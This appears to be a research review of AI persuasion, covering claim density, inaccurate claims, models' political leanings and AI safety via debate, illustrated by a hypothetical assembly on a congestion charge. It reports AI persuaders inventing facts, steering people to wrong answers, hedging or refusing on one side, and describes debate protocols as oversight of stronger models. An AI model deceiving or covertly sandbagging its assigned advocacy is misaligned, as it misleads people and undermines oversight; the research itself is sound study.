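Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think AI persuades mainly because of its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers considered words and claims together, claims were more strongly linked to persuasion. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. The slowed AI's ratings fell by about 12 points for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, but by only 6 or 7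 for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

Claim density also seems to explain much of why some methods were more persuasive than others in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The information prompt raised the number of claims more than any other strategy, and the reward model tended to pick replies with more claims, although it had no instruction to do so. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These comparisons are less decisive than the test with the slowed AI, because a prompt that asks for facts also changes a conversation's tone and structure.

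Claim density doesn't explain everything. When the analysis includes the slowed AI, people are about 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, though this could be chance. People may choose their claims slightly better, or 12 claims in short, slow messages may persuade less than 12 claims in long ones.

It is also unclear why extra claims would persuade. Each might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. In either case, the residents of our assembly would be responding to the content of the claims. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing what is on it. An advocate could then win by listing many minor points about bus timetables. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

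### Evidence that more is not always better

Shorter replies did not make an AI less persuasive in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), though we would expect them to if claims are what count. The participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with an AI that tried to change their mind. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another version, the AI was told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and belief fell by 13.8 points.

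The number of claims fell less sharply than the length of the replies, however. It dropped by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, because the AI mostly cut friendly remarks and kept the evidence. Even the short replies contained more claims than the slowed AI made in the debaters' experiment, though the two teams counted claims differently.

The expected loss is also small. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims would lower persuasion by about 2.6 points. The slowed AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell by two thirds, so if equal percentage cuts have equal effects, a cut of one third would mean a loss of only about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues had too few participants to reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points. Their best estimate still favours the short replies, and their margin of error allows for a loss of at most about 1.5 points. Their result is therefore just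 compatible with each extra claim helping less than the one before, but harder to reconcile with every claim adding the same amount.

Removing the evidence altogether made a much clearer difference. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. An AI told to inform people rather than persuade them did about as well as the standard version. Evidence seems necessary for a large effect, at least on this subject, but a moderate amount may be enough.

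The subject may be part of the reason. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave gives the AI a specific claim to answer, and one fact about the rod along the top of the flag may persuade them more than twenty facts about rockets. Opponents of a congestion charge may have a dozen different objections, so an advocate that hasn't been told which one matters to a resident has more reason to cover them all. But personalisation added little in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, even when the AI had been given people's reasons in advance, which weakens this explanation.

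In a more direct challenge, Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more named sources and numbers changed people's minds no more than conversations with fewer. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from their second experiment for ten persuasion strategies, from 1 to 5. The strategy most closely linked to persuasion was urging people to do something, such as phoning their state representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt.

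These ratings measure something different from claim density. "Most drivers would save ten minutes" is a fact-checkable claim, but it names no source and contains only one number. A chatbot could make 30 claims like that and still get a low rating for evidence.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to. They may use more statistics when someone resists, which would hide any benefit the statistics have, and they may suggest phoning a representative only once someone has started to agree. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect. The claim-density studies mostly avoid the problem by comparing groups randomly assigned to different prompts or models.

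The information prompt made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive, and because it was randomly assigned, this effect needs another explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the same prompt, and it worked especially well for two other OpenAI models, the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that it raised support for petitions about three times as much as a random selection of other prompts. Perhaps some models follow the instruction so rigidly that they stop doing other things that persuade people. Or perhaps Americans have already heard most of the facts about immigration and the minimum wage, though that wouldn't explain why the prompt helped Claude with the same audience. Chen and colleagues didn't count claims, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 made more claims even as it became less persuasive.

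On balance, claim density is the best available explanation for why AI is more persuasive than people, who can't type fast enough to make as many claims. It is less useful for predicting which of two AI advocates will win, because both can produce more claims than a listener needs.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An advocate that makes many factual claims may not leave residents better informed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The update that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The researchers estimate that an advocate with every setting tuned for persuasion would make 22.5 claims per conversation,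 30% of them inaccurate, whereas the average advocate made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

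Listeners don't correct for this. People in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones, and about as strongly associated with being persuaded. If the advocate for the congestion charge invents a fall in asthma cases in another city, residents will probably give it the same weight as a real one.

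If true and false claims persuade equally well, a campaign should be able to replace its advocate's false claims with true ones without making it less persuasive. Deleting the false claims without replacing them might make the advocate slightly less persuasive, and would put it at a greater disadvantage against a rival that keeps its own. The models trained to imitate persuasive conversations became about 5 percentage points more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

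## Are some positions easier to argue than others?

Some positions are easier to argue than others, but often by less than the published results suggest. The largest reported differences between two sides of an issue come from experiments in which each side spoke to different listeners. True positions are easier to argue, mainly because many listeners already lean towards the right answer. An AI advocate's training can also favour one position, and organisers would find this advantage hard to notice.

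### Truth

A single false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. A whole position might still gain from being true, because listeners may know things that support it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who tried to steer them to the right or the wrong answer, decided at random for each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

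A follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the change from working alone.

| Persuader | Working alone | Steered to the right answer | Steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 (+12.2) | 55.1 (−15.1) |
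| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 (+7.8) | 62.4 (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 (+8.3) | 57.8 (−17.5) |

People chose the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer only 45% of the time when Claude argued for that. This gives right answers a large case advantage by win rate, but people working alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude's arguments moved people slightly more towards the wrong answer (15 points) than towards the right one (12 points).

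Persuaders arguing for right answers could change fewer answers, since only 30% were left to correct. The Elo scale roughly adjusts for this. On it, Claude moved people about 119 points towards right answers and 113 towards wrong ones, compared with 71 and 61 for the paid humans and 89 and 139 for DeepSeek. Being right therefore made the persuaders little or no more persuasive on a consistent basis, and right answers had an advantage mostly because of what the quiz takers already knew.

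Claude's style may help explain this. Its persuasive advantage over the human partners was associated with its heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally", which can be used to argue for either a right or a wrong answer.

So truth may help an advocate more on some points about the congestion charge than on others. Residents who have sat in the city's traffic know something about it, so a true claim that fits their experience has an advantage. Few of them will know how a charge affects shop rents, and a false claim about rents may persuade them as well as a true one unless the other advocate can show them evidence they can check.

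The advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as the quiz went on. Claude's success at pushing wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These people may have learned to distrust Claude, or they may have been better informed and harder to persuade. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference, which supports the first explanation.

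An assembly that meets over several days gives residents a similar chance to learn, provided they know enough to catch an advocate's mistakes. A resident who takes the bus every day might notice that the advocate for the charge has the fares wrong, and then doubt its air quality figures. That would hurt the case for the charge even if those figures were sound.

The true position ought to be easier to argue when the subject is a conspiracy theory. Experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that AI can argue people out of such theories, especially with evidence. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues review found that GPT-4 could durably reduce conspiracy beliefs, and that just getting people to reflect on their own uncertainty also helped.

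The evidence that AI can strengthen conspiracy beliefs is less direct. DeepSeek's 17.5-point effect is an average across questions about conspiracies, finance, trivia and illusions. It shows that AI can mislead people, but not how much it can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. The audiences also differ, because Costello and colleagues recruited people who already believed a theory. For a fair comparison, researchers could take people who are unsure about a theory and randomly assign them to hear AI argue for or against it.

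### Direction and audience

The most striking difference between two sides appeared in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Every model was roughly twice as persuasive when it argued for the policy as when it argued against it. The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points for both issues combined.

| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
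|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Each chatbot talked only to people who disagreed with it, so the chatbots arguing for these policies may have had larger effects because their audience was easier to persuade, not because their case was easier to make. Suppose the arguments on both sides are equally good, so that 30% of waverers switch sides whichever advocate they hear, while firm believers never switch. If 80% of opponents are waverers but only 40% of supporters are, the advocate for the policy will convert 24% of its audience, twice the 12% that the advocate against it will convert.

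Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that the result could also reflect who signs up for paid online surveys or which issues the researchers chose. On both issues, arguing for the policy also meant arguing for the more Democratic position, so even with matched audiences, the experiment couldn't have separated an advantage for Democratic positions from an advantage for proposing a change.

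The same problem affects part of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study of real elections by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. In Massachusetts, they asked people about a 2024 ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. An AI arguing for legalisation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. An AI arguing against it lowered support among strong supporters by only 5.6 points. Again, the two advocates spoke to different people, and the groups were small (99 opponents and 209 supporters).

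For the 193 people with milder views, Lin and colleagues randomly chose which side each person heard. The two audiences ended up 22.7 points apart, a very large gap. But this part of the experiment had no control group, so each side could have moved its audience about 11 points, or one side could have moved its audience about 20 points and the other about 3.

### Harris and Trump

In late summer 2024, the presidential part of the study randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to an AI supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on average.

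Press accounts disagree about which candidate's voters moved more. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump voters moved more, shifting 3.9 points towards Harris.

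The study's own statistical analysis fits Bailey and Torres's version. It implies that the two advocates' audiences ended up 3.7 points apart among people one standard deviation more favourable to Trump than average, and 2.1 points apart among people one standard deviation more favourable to Harris. Neither advocate much changed the preferences of people who already agreed with it, so most of the 3.7 points must come from the advocate for Harris and most of the 2.1 points from the advocate for Trump. But the data only just rule out equal gaps.

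Harris's advocate also had a slight lead on voting intentions. The share of people planning to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to her advocate, and the share planning to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to his. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. There was no control group, so the figures may also include changes that the advocates didn't cause. If either candidate had a case advantage in these conversations, it was small.

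Each advocate also raised its own candidate's supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but did not clearly affect turnout intentions among the other candidate's supporters. An advocate for a position with many lukewarm supporters might therefore gain votes in a referendum without changing anyone's mind. This matters less in an assembly, where nearly everyone will vote.

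### Evidence and accuracy

A position may also be easier to argue because more evidence supports it. Lin and colleagues show how much persuasion depends on evidence in general. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and told some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap between the two advocates' audiences from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. When the advocate for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki avoided facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival.

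Chen and colleagues warn that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at the task in other ways, so these results may exaggerate the role of evidence. Still, if an advocate's persuasiveness depends mostly on facts, the side with more good facts should have an advantage.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims across countries and models, although all the AIs had instructions to stick to the facts. There may have been fewer good facts to support these candidates, so their advocates ran out sooner. The models may also have learned less of the evidence for right-leaning candidates, in which case a better-informed advocate would have made fewer mistakes.

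The checking method may also explain some of the difference. An AI rated each passage from 0 to 100, and the examples in the study suggest that it penalised bias as well as falsehood, so the scores aren't a simple count of false claims. One passage mentioned Trump's promise not to cut Social Security and Medicare. The checker confirmed that he had made the promise, but gave the passage 75 because it left out his earlier statements. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity. Since it penalised bias on both sides, the checking method doesn't explain the whole gap.

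Whatever its cause, the inaccuracy didn't clearly lose the right-leaning side any votes. In the American experiment, the difference between the two advocates' effects on voting intentions was within the margin of error. We would expect this if listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, because the side with better evidence then gains little over a rival that is free to invent some.

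### When both directions face the same audience

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison of liberal and conservative positions. The researchers had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly chose whether the person would talk to an AI for three minutes and which side it would argue, then asked the person to support or oppose the proposal.

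Advocates instructed to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds that someone would take that side by 2.16, while those instructed to argue the liberal side multiplied the odds of taking theirs by 1.54. These effects equal about 134 and 75 points on the Elo scale. Half the difference, about 30 points, would be the case advantage of the conservative positions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the more liberal positions seemed easier to argue.

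The positions may not explain even this 30-point difference. It is small enough to be chance, and the two sides used different models. On gun control, for instance, the conservative advocates included Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the liberal ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could therefore reflect the models' skill, and swapping the models between sides would show whether it does.

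Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people changed their views less when an AI argued against their own party. But in the presidential experiment, people changed their views mainly when they talked to the other side's advocate, possibly because a committed Harris voter has almost no room to move further towards Harris, whereas a Democrat may well be undecided about a particular tax proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues had expected no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want to see the result replicated before relying on it. We can't yet say whether a sympathetic audience is generally easier or harder to persuade.

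### The model's own leanings

A position can also be easier for a particular model to argue because that model already favours it. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas, models did better when defending the side they had picked beforehand. This was also true in consultancy, where a model had no opponent.

The models didn't write better arguments for their preferred side, though. Carro and colleagues had another AI, GPT-5-chat, judge pairs of arguments, each pair written by one model for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against that model's leaning as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence, more examples and more attacks on the other side.

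Carro and colleagues suggest this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that a debater arguing against its own leaning was usually defending the side the judge also disliked. It brought more evidence because it had more objections to answer, but it still lost.

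If that is right, human audiences might respond differently. People disagree about many questions on which AI models agree, so a side that an AI judge rejects may start with half the audience in its favour. The additional evidence might also sway residents, since prompts that call for evidence often make AI more persuasive, but the attacking style might put them off. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, people changed their minds less when the chatbot challenged or rebutted them more, though chatbots may also argue harder with people who resist. An experiment with human judges could test this directly by having the same model argue for and against its own leaning before randomly chosen listeners.

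### The supplier's choices

The company that supplies a model partly shapes its political leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues put 46 policy questions from a large American survey to 41 models, and every model's answers fell on the Democratic side of the scale. They then compared three models with their versions from before post-training. Those earlier versions were mostly near the political centre, and post-training moved all three towards the position of strong Democrats.

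Models from different suppliers also differ in how often their answers lean liberal or conservative. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave several models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, a panel of AI judges classed 30% of Mistral Large 3's answers as liberal and 6% as conservative. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 20% and 13%.

These leanings seem to do little by themselves. Models that discussed an issue without instructions to take a side had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The risk for an assembly is that a leaning carries over into advocacy, so that a model argues less convincingly for the position it leans against.

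Refusals were extremely rare in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the first, every chatbot carried out its task. In the second, Claude refused to persuade the participant in one conversation and discussed both sides instead. But the experiments' topics, the minimum wage and college tuition, are ordinary political issues. A supplier might restrict its model more on subjects such as assisted dying or vaccination, because it could worry about causing harm.

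Refusing in this way would put the advocate's side at a serious disadvantage. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a conversation in which the AI presented both sides had no more effect than no conversation at all. If the advocate for the charge presented both sides while its rival argued normally, the residents would in effect hear only the case against.

Half-hearted advocacy is harder to detect than refusal, because the model still argues the side it was assigned. An advocate could add "though experts disagree" to every argument for one side and to none for the other. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their minds less in conversations with more hedging, though this too is only a correlation.

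Giving both sides the same system removes a gap in skill but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the charge leads by 100 Elo points when one supplier's model argues both sides, but by only 20 with another supplier's model and with two equally matched human debaters. The other 80 points probably come from the first model, though organisers who saw only its debates might put the whole lead down to the strength of the case. The human debaters are important because comparing the models with one another won't reveal a bias that they all share.

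Suspicion of an AI's supplier can also make a position harder to argue. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most economists. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds, some of them read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. If the residents believe that AI companies favour road pricing, the advocate for the charge may be at a disadvantage, even if the belief is false.

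### Which advantages should stand

One way to judge whether an advantage is fair is to ask whether the residents would still accept it if they knew where it came from. They would have no reason to complain if they learned that the charge won because other cities' charges had cut traffic, but they would want to hear the case again if the opposing advocate's supplier turned out to have trained it to hedge.

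By this test, an advantage should stand if it comes from truth, good evidence, or the residents' own interests and values. A hospital cleaner who would have to pay the charge every morning is entitled to find the case against it convincing. If the assembly contains far too many cyclists or drivers, the organisers should recruit a more representative group rather than adjust the advocates.

Advantages that come from a model's leanings or a supplier's restrictions are distortions, because they have nothing to do with the charge or the people it affects. Invented evidence is a distortion even when it supports the better side, because the residents would stop relying on it once they knew it was invented.

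Residents' prior beliefs are a harder case. The quiz takers' head start came from knowledge, but some residents may arrive convinced by a rumour, for example that the council has already signed the contract for the cameras. If the organisers adjust the advocates to remove the rumour's influence, they also weaken the influence of what other residents correctly know. But they can publish the contract records and let both advocates refer to them.

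Some restrictions on an advocate also help keep its arguments accurate. If a model refuses to claim without evidence that the charge will close the hospital, the residents are better off. The organisers should accept that restriction as long as the advocate for the charge must meet the same standard of evidence when it promises cleaner air.

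## Do lay judges find the right answer when equally able AIs argue opposite sides?

On questions of fact, lay judges usually do better after hearing two equally able AIs than after hearing one. Their accuracy depends heavily on the question. They were right 88% of the time about short stories, where the debaters could show them genuine quotations, 70% of the time about claims on COVID-19, and 58% of the time about little-known technologies. These figures apply to only part of what an assembly has to decide, because a question like whether a city should charge drivers has no factually right answer.

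### Why rivalry might favour the truth

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as something to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

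Lying might be harder than arguing honestly because a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. Suppose the advocate for the congestion charge claims that a charge in another city halved traffic, and its rival produces traffic counts showing a fall of 10%. The first advocate must explain the counts away, perhaps by claiming that the sensors were broken, and the rival can then ask for the repair records. Each new lie gives the rival another claim to challenge, while an honest advocate can keep citing the same facts.

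A debate can also be much shorter than the full argument behind it. If every statement has ten possible replies, six turns allow a million different debates, but the judge needs to hear only one. As long as both sides choose their best replies, the loser could not have won by replying differently. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end and see who played better. This fails if one side argues badly, because a true answer can then lose to an objection that a better debater would have rebutted.

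In their own experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two AI debaters who could see the whole digit then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won for 89% of the images, even though its opponent could use whichever false digit worked best. When the opponent didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won for only 74%, because the opponent could adapt its argument as the pixels appeared.

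Unlike the program, which had no opinions about digits, people have opinions about most public questions. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other debater may be unable to persuade the judge otherwise.

### Stories the judges had not read

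Two early studies by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters in both studies were people rather than AIs.

The next year, Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates, again between people. They recruited 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

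Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they heard only one side. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies. A judge who hears a single expert has to work out what that expert is leaving out, whereas in a debate the rival has a strong incentive to supply it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

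The debates that judges got wrong suggest why shorter debates might fail. In a third of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. In 46%, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. These percentages are rough because there were only about 24 mistakes. An assembly could deal with early stopping by requiring another round of replies before the vote, but whether important evidence gets used depends on the quality of the advocates.

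Debate made no clear difference when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, in which a single AI argues for one answer. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and responded poorly to its opponent. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, but in only 74% of those where it argued for the right answer, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognise while its honest ones left judges unsure.

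In 2024, Khan and colleagues got AI debaters to help human judges find the right answer. They used a newer version of GPT-4, which drafted 16 arguments at a time and used the one it rated most persuasive. Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Those who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who just read the transcript. Judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

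Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Skill seems to help the honest side more when it has an opponent to answer, because a skilled honest debater can find the quotation that exposes the lie, while a dishonest consultant working alone can use the same skill to hide it. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, although neither change was statistically clear.

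Khan and colleagues' study found this pattern with AI judges, but human judges' accuracy hardly depended on the debaters' strength. If the pattern did hold for an assembly's residents, improving both advocates equally would bring the residents closer to the truth.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and the judges were not typical members of the public. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly practised debaters, and Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21. The judges also had no reason to prefer either answer, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Few residents would be so undecided before a debate about a congestion charge.

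### Claims people already have views about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which many people had made up their minds. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. Each person judged several claims, some after a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o and others after a consultancy. The AIs had reference sources to cite.

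Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 60%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics equally, by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a much larger advantage for mainstream judges, 15 points against 5 for sceptics, but they compare debate with consultancy. Most of the difference between the groups arises because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7 points and raised sceptics' by 5.

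Among judges who started with the right answer, 60% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics ended up wrong after a consultant argued unopposed for the wrong one. Judges were much less likely to be misled when a rival argued the other side. Of the mainstream judges who started out right, about 13% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy, even though about half of the consultants were arguing for the truth.

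Debate was less effective at correcting people who were confidently wrong. Only a third of the judges who had been at least 70% confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 62% of those with low confidence. This fits Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias. But the study is a weaker test of that worry than it may appear, because the two groups of judges, who differed in their general view of the pandemic, began with almost the same accuracy (64% and 62%). A judge's general view therefore did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim right. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

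In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study in which general and specific beliefs were more closely linked. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to get specific questions about their history wrong. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

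The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate a little. The debate group happened to start worse than guessing, and unsure people who answer twice tend to drift back towards 50%. Two other groups, which read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion, started at about 50%. One improved by 11 points and the other by 4, and neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Averaged over the three groups, accuracy rose by about 10 points, to 58%.

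| Study | Debaters | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

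Accuracy after debate falls as the questions become more like those in public life. The newer models are surely not worse debaters, so the difference must lie in the task or the judges. The most likely reason is that debaters arguing about a story could prove what the text said, so judges had reliable evidence when a certified quotation contradicted one side. Carro and colleagues' judges had only two confident accounts of an unfamiliar technology and nothing to check them against.

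An experiment with AI judges supports this explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which mostly summarised the objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but residents who can't check a traffic forecast are in much the same position as the judges in those two.

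### Judging in groups

An assembly decides as a group. Carro and colleagues tested group decisions by combining the answers of people who had judged the same topic into small-group votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65%. Confidence was a useful guide, since people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

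In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. This did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A real assembly has far more time and can call for evidence, so this result is a weak reason to skip discussion.

Carro and colleagues also found a sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones, though the judges in this test were AIs. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had them read a debate and deliberate. In panels of three, outnumbered judges who held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

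If people behaved like this, discussion would slowly spread errors through an assembly. But the pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, 28% of the outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it, while only 11% of those with the right answer gave it up. Carro and colleagues also point out that the copies of Claude may simply have been more likely to keep the false beliefs they had been told to hold. The mixed-panel result is a reason to want a varied assembly, which random selection is meant to provide.

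### When the dishonest side has more computing power

We can't learn from the experiments how debates between far more capable AIs would turn out, so some researchers have approached the question mathematically. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can check only simple steps could in principle settle extremely complicated questions by watching a debate. But their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With real machines, an honest debater might need too many steps to ever finish defending a true answer, and a dishonest one might exploit that.

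Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, devised rules that remove this advantage for certain problems. An honest debater needs to do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and it still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge's work stays small as well. The simplest version has three steps:

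1. The first debater writes out every step of the reasoning behind its answer.
2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, the first debater wins, and if it is wrong, the second one does.

Suppose the advocate for the charge presents a traffic forecast that takes a million steps to calculate. Its rival names one step as wrong, and the residents check only that step. If the forecast is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the rival can find it by repeating the calculation. If every step is right, the rival loses whichever step it names. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest advocate, because it can't create an error in a correct calculation or make a false one free of errors.

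In another version, the first debater states the result at the halfway point instead of showing the whole calculation. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one.

The theory can also cope with judges who are sometimes wrong. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the judge accepts a true answer when an honest debater defends it, whatever the opponent does. Let *s* be the highest probability that the judge accepts a false answer when an honest debater attacks it. The rules work if:

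c > 1/2 > s

A small advantage for the correct side can be enough, because the debate can be repeated. If each verdict is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent verdicts is right about 98% of the time.

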